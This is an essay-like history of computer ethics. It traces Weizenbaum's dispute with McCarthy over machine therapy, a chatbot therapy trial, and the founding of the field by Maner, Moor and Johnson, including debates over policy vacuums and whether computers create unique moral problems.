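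Angus was more sympathetic, but he noticed that Weizenbaum had said much more about calculation than about the judgement he wanted to protect from it. Without an account of judgement, it is hard to tell which tasks require it. A judge who sentences a murderer presumably needs wisdom. It is less clear that a clerk who sets the fine for late payment does, although both make legal decisions about people.

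### The quarrel with McCarthy

McCarthy wrote a hostile review of the book in the spring of 1976. On 16 April, Weizenbaum (1976) answered the objections one by one in *A Response to John McCarthy*. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy repeatedly blamed the book on "new left" politics and on quarrels over appointments at MIT. Weizenbaum compared this to the earlier habit of calling opponents "pinko" or "commie".

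Some of the objections rested on misreadings. McCarthy thought Weizenbaum had claimed that computers could never reason as powerfully as people, and that researchers should give up on any problem they had not solved in twenty years. But Weizenbaum had written in the book that he saw no way to set a bound on a computer's intelligence, and that it would be wrong to call something impossible merely because people did not yet know how to do it. Lederberg made a similar mistake when he wrote that Weizenbaum prophesied that machines would never match human creative imagination. Weizenbaum was partly to blame because, as Lederberg also pointed out, he kept switching between belittling what artificial intelligence had achieved and warning about what it might achieve.

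McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed more deeply about science. McCarthy challenged Weizenbaum to show him a way to knowledge besides science. Weizenbaum replied that science impoverishes people's view of life only when they take it to be the sole legitimate view, and asked how McCarthy knew that his children were biologically his. This is a good question, since few parents check, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a parent who doubted the answer would probably want a scientific test. Weizenbaum needed a question that science could not settle even in principle, and questions about what people ought to do were the obvious candidates. He came close to this at the end of his reply, where he asked whether any authentic model of man could do without moral thinking.

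McCarthy's most serious objection was about who would decide particular cases. Weizenbaum had written that anyone with a firm sense of their own identity doesn't need to ask how to act. McCarthy found this menacing because he thought applying it to a particular case would take a priesthood. Weizenbaum was puzzled, since he had meant that people don't need experts to tell them right from wrong. His reply answers the charge that he wanted moral authorities, but not the problem of what to do when two sincere people disagree about a piece of research. Buchanan raised that problem more gently. He wrote that nobody knows another scientist's conscience, so it is not much comfort to hear that the scientist has consulted it.

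Buchanan was also disturbed that Weizenbaum asked why anyone should have to explain a refusal to do dangerous research. He argued that the public and its representatives could not make informed decisions if scientists gave no reasons. He was surely right. Weizenbaum himself complained that, with the Pentagon's systems, nobody could find the reasons behind a decision and argue with them.

Weizenbaum and McCarthy also argued about speech recognition research. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy accused him of claiming that the Defense Department funded it in order to listen in on telephone calls. Weizenbaum denied having said this. He had written that the sponsor saw the work as a step towards an automated battlefield, and had added his own opinion that governments and other large organisations would use it for snooping. He supported this opinion with a *New York Times* report of August 1975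 that the National Security Agency was intercepting almost all cable and telex traffic out of the country and using computers to sort it. He thought only technical limits had kept telephone calls out of that system.

Lederberg (1976) agreed with Weizenbaum that speech recognition might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but added that it might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. He was less confident than Weizenbaum that dangerous inventions could be identified in advance. Automatic dictation and captions are now ordinary, and captions help deaf people especially. Weizenbaum underestimated such uses, but his forecast about surveillance could still be correct, because a program that captions lectures can also transcribe tapped calls.

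### If the machine cured people

McCarthy remarked that computers should not do a task that nobody should do, and Weizenbaum agreed. He later made almost the same point his minimal rule for computer scientists, which Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) records as "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". That rule does not forbid machine therapy, because both men thought that people should sometimes practise psychotherapy. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with letting a machine do it if the patients got better.

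Weizenbaum answered that a prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders. The operation does harm, and he thought machine therapy would too. Surgeons who spend years cutting and sewing may come to see everyone, including themselves, as objects. He feared that patients who took their troubles to a computer would come to see themselves as objects too, and that this view of human beings would greatly damage human culture. He could not see how anyone could call that a cure in a full sense of the word.

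The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because doctors can observe the damage a lobotomy does, while Weizenbaum offered no evidence that talking to a computer makes people think of themselves as objects. Lederberg's review suggests a less alarming comparison. In a passage missing from the March version, he pointed out that patients do most of the work of understanding themselves and that a machine might help them as a book does. Few people think a self-help book degrades its reader. However, a book doesn't pretend to listen, and ELIZA's pretence of listening had troubled Weizenbaum.

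Lederberg also asked whether anyone could show by experiment that machine therapy works. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants the chatbot for four weeks and put 104 on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell by about 6.1 points on average with the chatbot and 2.6 points without it. Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

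A trial like this can show whether a program relieves symptoms over a few weeks, and this one did. Because the other group got no treatment, the trial can't show whether the chatbot is as good as a therapist, or how much of the benefit came from getting attention and expecting to improve. Researchers could test part of Weizenbaum's objection by asking patients, before and after treatment, how they see themselves and other people. They could not test his fear about human culture in the same way, because the people on the waiting list and the people using the chatbot share a culture.

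The rating of the bond is harder to interpret. McCarthy would presumably have counted it in the chatbot's favour. Weizenbaum might have found it the most disturbing result, because patients felt they had a relationship with something that, in his view, could not understand them. Whether that wrongs a patient who knows the chatbot is a program and feels better is a moral question, which we can't answer by measuring the bond more accurately.

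Weizenbaum's objection is strongest when a hospital replaces therapists it could afford to keep. But Colby had proposed his system for hospitals with too few therapists. Many of their patients would otherwise have waited a long time for treatment or received none, and in his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum never weighs the harm of leaving them without help.

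## How did computer ethics get its name and become a subject of study?

In 1976, the year Weizenbaum's book came out, the philosopher Walter Maner was teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia. He noticed that the cases he gave his students often became more complicated when computers were involved, and he thought some raised problems that would not have existed without computers. He decided that such problems needed their own branch of applied ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered the name "information ethics" before choosing "computer ethics".

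Maner defined the field as the study of ethical problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". Suppose a hospital moves its paper files onto a computer. If more staff can now read them without permission, the computer has aggravated an old confidentiality problem. If researchers can combine the files with other records and infer an illness that a patient never mentioned to a doctor, the computer has transformed the problem, because nobody has repeated anything she said in confidence. In *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, Maner (1996) gave an example of a problem that computers created. A hospital in Washington, D.C., used a system that counted the days since 1 January 1900 and could not store a number above 32,767. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768, the system collapsed, and the staff had to work by hand.

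By his own account, Maner was ready to design a curriculum by the autumn of 1977, and soon afterwards began teaching one of the first university courses devoted entirely to computer ethics. He also wrote a *Starter Kit* for other teachers. Histories date it to either 1978 or 1980, and both dates are correct, since Bynum lists an edition that Maner published himself in 1978 and another that Helvetia Press published in 1980. The kit gave teachers a rationale for the course, descriptions for university catalogues, teaching tips, and discussions of privacy, computer crime, computer decisions, dependence on technology and professional codes. A computer ethics "Starter Kit" advertised in 1992 for $525 was a different product, with three videotapes and two monographs.

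Bynum, who attended one of Maner's workshops in 1978 and designed his own course the next year, writes that the name had caught on by the early 1980s. But Maner remembers that in 1976 he could hardly convince anyone that "computer ethics" was not an oxymoron, and that even after the *Starter Kit* appeared he couldn't interest the academic establishment of either philosophy or computer science. He writes that the subject survived as "an underground movement" within the American Association of Philosophy Teachers. Both men may be right if the name caught on mainly with the people who came to the workshops.

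Maner designed his first course mainly for computer science students, and there was some evidence that they needed it. In 1977 Donn Parker asked professionals from several fields, most of them in computing, to judge 47 invented cases. In one case, a police clerk sent a company the arrest records of its new employees as a favour. Nine of the 33 people who analysed it saw no ethical issue. Maner later warned against using results like this to turn the course into training in the profession's rules. He had modelled computer ethics on medical ethics, as Southern Connecticut State University explains in its introduction to the field. He wanted students to learn how to reason about a case, whatever they concluded.

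### Moor's vacuums

In 1983 Bynum, who edited the journal *Metaphilosophy*, announced an essay competition on computer ethics. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, won with *What Is Computer Ethics?*, which opened the journal's special issue in October 1985.

Moor defined computer ethics as the analysis of "the nature and social impact of computer technology" and the work of forming and justifying policies for its ethical use. By policies he meant personal rules as well as social ones. He wrote that a typical problem begins with a policy vacuum, in which a computer lets people do something new and they have no rules for it, or only rules that seem inadequate. Often they also face a conceptual vacuum, in which they lack the clear concepts needed to write a rule.

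His example is the protection of computer programs. Anyone who wants to write a rule against copying programs has to decide what a program is. If it is an idea or an algorithm, perhaps nobody can own it. If it is the expression of an idea, like a novel, copyright traditionally protects it. If it is a process, like a method of curing rubber, a patent traditionally does. The choice also affects what counts as the same program. Suppose a rival rewrites a payroll program in another programming language, so that it does the same calculations in the same order but hardly a line of text matches. Someone who thinks of a program as a text may see two programs, while someone who thinks of it as a process will see one.

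American courts were already working on this question. Rapaport (1986), reviewing an anthology on computer ethics, notes that the Supreme Court had concluded in *Diamond v. Diehr* that some software could be patented, and that the ruling in *Apple v. Franklin* had favored copyright. According to Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985*, Franklin had copied Apple's operating system so literally that it left in the name of an Apple engineer. Franklin admitted the copying but argued that nobody could copyright an operating system. The case fits Moor's account well because the dispute was over what kind of thing Franklin had copied.

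Moor excluded cases in which the computer was incidental. A burglar who steals office equipment, including computers, has clearly done wrong, and the ordinary rules about theft cover it. In a basic problem of computer ethics, the computer must play an essential part, and people must be uncertain what to do or even how to understand the situation. This made the subject quite different from a professional code like ACM's. Moor wrote that computer ethics is not "a fixed set of rules which one shellacs and hangs on ...".

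### Why computers produce so many vacuums

Moor argued that computers are revolutionary because they are logically malleable, meaning that people can shape them to do any activity that they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and connecting logical operations. People can vary the number and kind of states and operations in a computer, and let the states stand for anything, such as a number, a letter or a vote. Moor did not think computers were special because they were cheap and plentiful, since pencils are too. He also did not think it was enough that they had become smaller, faster and easier to use, since a better can opener is still only a can opener. He concluded from their malleability that it is a mistake to think of computers as big calculators and to give scientific uses priority over uses such as word processing.

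He argued that the malleability of computers makes computer ethics very important in practice. People would use such malleable machines for an enormous range of activities, he reasoned, which would transform many activities and institutions and leave people without adequate policies and concepts. He thought such vacuums were typical of basic problems in computer ethics.

Moor supported his claim about institutions by comparing computers with the machines of the Industrial Revolution. In England, inventors introduced and improved those machines in the late eighteenth century, but society changed most in the nineteenth, after the machines had spread. He thought that computers had spent forty years in the introduction stage and were entering the permeation stage. In the first stage people ask how well a computer does a job, and in the second they begin to ask what the job is and why it is worth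 doing.

Moor's main example was voting. Computers had counted votes for years, and people could ask how efficiently they did it. But in the 1984 presidential election, American television networks used computers to project the winner while people were still voting in more than half the states. Moor wrote that the question was now "What is a fair election?", and he asked whether some people should know the outcome before they vote. He expected similar questions about money once payments became electronic, and about education once computers did some of the teaching.

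The networks' projections exposed a policy vacuum, but the malleability of computers was only part of the cause. Any quick way of reporting early results would raise the same question in a country with several time zones, and the networks could have withheld their projections until the polls closed. The general argument also gives little support for the step from what computers can do to what people will do with them. Computers were malleable in the 1950s too, but few homes or schools had one because they cost too much. Moor allowed for this by calling low prices and ease of use "enabling conditions", and his forecast that computers would spread through most institutions has come true.

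### What the user cannot see

Moor knew that some readers would not share his vision of a computer revolution, so he added an argument that did not depend on it. A person may know exactly what goes into a computer and what comes out, but have little idea what happens in between. Moor called this the invisibility factor and thought it often led to policy vacuums.

One kind is invisible abuse, in which someone deliberately uses a computer's hidden operations to do wrong. Moor's classic case is a bank programmer who steals fractions of a cent. If an account earns $1.237 in interest, the bank credits the customer with $1.23, and the programmer has the computer pay the remaining 0.7 of a cent into his own account. If 100,000 accounts each lose half a cent a month, he collects $500 a month, and no customer is likely to notice. Moor also described the "414s", Milwaukee teenagers who used home computers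 and telephone lines to get into a New York hospital, a California bank and a nuclear weapons laboratory. A Texas oil company couldn't understand why it was always outbid for drilling rights in Alaska until it found that a rival was tapping its data lines.

Programs can also contain invisible programming values, judgements about what matters that a programmer builds in and a user never sees. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, sometimes suggested an American flight when a better one was available. Braniff, a rival that went bankrupt for a while, sued over the bias. Moor pointed out that even a fair-minded programmer has to choose how to order the airlines and how far from the requested time to search. A seemingly neutral alphabetical list would put American ahead of United.

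Sometimes programmers don't notice the choice they are making. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania trained on a simulator that could produce one malfunction as a result of another, but not two independent malfunctions at once. In the 1979 accident, they faced simultaneous, independent malfunctions. Perhaps nobody thought about this omission, so calling it a value is a bit of a stretch, but it had the same effect as deciding that operators didn't need to prepare for that type of accident.

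Moor thought invisible complex calculation was perhaps the most disturbing kind of invisibility. In 1976 mathematicians at the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two adjacent areas match. They divided the problem into thousands of cases, which computers took more than a thousand hours to work through. People can understand the program and inspect any step of the calculation, but nobody can inspect every step. This differs from Weizenbaum's complaint, which was about programs that nobody understood.

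A mistake about map colouring would do little harm, but Moor noted that the military also used computers to help decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Officers may have no time to confirm what a computer tells them, yet deciding without computers may be even more dangerous. He did not say what the policy should be, but he suggested that computers might help to make hidden things visible if people knew where to direct them. This worked for the four-colour theorem in 2005, when the mathematician Georges Gonthier had a proof-checking program verify every step of a proof, so a sceptic now has to trust only the checker. Checking a missile warning would be much harder, because it depends on uncertain signals and has to be judged in minutes.

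Wiener had worried about computers and nuclear war in 1960, but Moor's article doesn't mention him, Weizenbaum or Maner. The article has no list of references, so Moor may still have read them. He certainly knew Weizenbaum's work, because Joho the Blog describes an earlier essay in which Moor discusses Weizenbaum's objection that computers are too alien to human life to make decisions about it. Bynum got the name of the field from Maner, and Moor may well have got it from Bynum's competition.

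### Johnson's textbook

Deborah Johnson was Maner's colleague in the philosophy department at Old Dominion. In the late 1970s they argued about whether computers create wholly new moral problems, and she thought they did not. She then moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and won a grant to write teaching materials, which became *Computer Ethics* (1985), the first major textbook in the field. Its main text was only 110 pages long and mainly covered the responsibilities of computer professionals, privacy, the ownership of software, and the distribution of technology and power. In *Computers, Information and Ethics*, Mitcham (1995) judged the second edition the best general textbook available.

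In the preface to the third edition of *Computer Ethics* (2001), Johnson explains that she opened each chapter with short scenarios, as in earlier editions, to draw in readers impatient with theory. In one scenario from the introduction, John has let Mary borrow a software package and copy it. Neither has read the licence very carefully, and the student has to decide whether either of them did anything wrong. In her chapter on philosophical ethics, Johnson says that students should state the reasons for their moral beliefs and then examine them critically. A student who says that Mary stole the program, for example, would have to explain how, since John still has it and the manufacturer has lost at most a sale.

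Johnson's own answer, in the second and third editions, was that making an illegal copy of proprietary software is immoral because it is illegal. If she is right, the lawmakers who fill this policy vacuum help to create the wrong, rather than just recognising one that already existed. The rounding theft is different, because it would be wrong even if no law mentioned computers.

On the first page of her 1985 textbook, Johnson wrote that computers "pose new versions of standard moral problems and moral dilemmas". The anthology she edited with John Snapper that year is less definite. According to Rapaport, who reviewed it, the introduction distinguishes new problems, old problems with "odd twists", and old problems that technology has made more urgent. These categories are very close to Maner's "created", "transformed" and "aggravated", so Johnson may have been less firmly opposed to him in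 1985 than later histories suggest. Rapaport also found that, apart from the editors' introductions, only one of the 33 readings was both by a philosopher and about computers, and he concluded that computer ethics was "barely in the process of becoming".

### Is stealing half a cent a new moral problem?

Moor called the rounding theft "an ordinary case of stealing". He included it in computer ethics because the computer is essential to it and banks need a policy for detecting it. This fits Johnson's view, since the theft is an old wrong committed by a new method. In 1996, Maner made a stronger claim about a version of the same crime.

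By then he had dropped "aggravated" from his definition, because he no longer thought a problem deserved special status merely because computers made it worse. He called a problem unique if computers were essential to it, if it exploited some property unique to them, and if it would not have arisen without them, at least in its present form. He tested for uniqueness by looking for a satisfactory analogy, meaning a similar case that involves some other machine and lets people apply their moral intuitions about it to the computer case.

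Maner compared the theft to a heating-oil distributor giving every customer one cup too little. The distributor may not have enough customers to make this worthwhile, and would need expensive meters to measure out the missing cup. A computer can move half a cent at a cost of far less than half a cent. Maner added that no victim loses anything that matters to them, and he called this "a kind of stealing that requires no taking". He mentioned a bank employee in Ontario who took $70,000 this way.

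But the two cases in the analogy differ in profitability, and Maner needed a moral difference. Even if the distributor had a free, perfect meter, most people would still say he was stealing oil, for the same reason they condemn the programmer: he takes what belongs to other people without asking, and the small amounts add up. The moral intuition about one case applies easily to the other, so the theft fails Maner's own test for a unique problem and is an old wrong that computers have made practical and hard to notice.

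Maner had a better example in copied software. A copied file can be identical to the original, and the owner still has the original, so he thought a university official was mistaken to call software piracy "ethically indistinguishable from shoplifting or theft". The usual intuition about theft doesn't apply here. Maner rejected photocopying as an analogy because photocopies are imperfect. But people copied recipes and tunes by hand long before computers, and a hand-copied recipe works as well as the original.

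Maner's and Johnson's views were closer than the word "unique" suggests. He accepted that some of the problems he described might have arisen in a less altered form without computers, and she had always granted that computers alter old problems in important ways. They still disagreed about whether anyone needs new moral principles. Maner thought so, but his examples don't show it. For instance, he argued that because computers are so easy to adapt, people have a duty to adapt them for disabled users, though they have no such duty for bicycles. The duty may be new, but it seems to follow from the familiar principle that people should help others when they can do so with little sacrifice.

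Johnson (2001) restated her view in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, describing the field's problems as "new species of traditional moral issues". Technology changes what she called the instrumentation of an action, the physical events that make it up. A few keystrokes can now release a virus that harms thousands of people, and a purchase may also leave a permanent record. She did not think old rules could be applied mechanically. Before people can decide how private e-mail should be, they have to decide whether it is more like a letter, a postcard or a telephone call.

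Johnson argued that people could not recognise a problem as moral unless it connected in some way with moral ideas they already had. This is probably true, but it makes her view hard to test, because any new problem that people recognise as moral will then count as a species of an old one. Müller, in *The History of Digital Ethics*, lists automated weapons and search engines among issues that "did not exist at all" before digital technology. Johnson could reply that automated weapons raise the old question of who is responsible for a killing. Whether a problem counts as new depends a good deal on how broadly one describes it. Her classification is probably more useful to a student, who at least learns where to start looking for reasons.

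### Would the field run out of problems?

If computer ethics typically deals with policy vacuums, people might eventually fill them all. Maner wrote in 1996 that policy vacuums are temporary, so the problems facing anyone who studies them keep changing. He also thought that some problems might arise because existing policies clash, and that writing more policies would not help with those. Johnson gave examples of vacuums that had already been filled. At first nobody had formal rules about who could read the files on a shared computer or who owned software, but by 2001 laws and customs covered both. Other vacuums had opened by then, including one over cookies, the small files that websites leave on visitors' computers.

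Moor's theory predicts that as long as people keep finding new uses for malleable machines, they will run into situations that their rules don't fit. It also helps explain why there is computer ethics but no tractor ethics, a question Maner borrowed from the computer scientist Donald Gotterbarn. A tractor does only a few things, so people can settle the rules for it.

Under Moor's theory, a problem can stop belonging to computer ethics even though the act itself hasn't changed. Once banks have a good policy for catching programmers who steal fractions of a cent, the theft no longer involves a policy vacuum, and it belongs with the burglary of office computers. Moor's full definition partly avoids this result because it includes justifying policies as well as forming them, so people can still ask whether a settled rule about software ownership is fair.

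In a 1999 lecture that Bynum quotes, Johnson predicted that computer ethics would stop being a separate field once it had "become ordinary ethics". Maner doubted in 1996 that there was yet much of a field, admitting that after fifteen years its scholars had not assembled "a critical mass of self-defining core issues".
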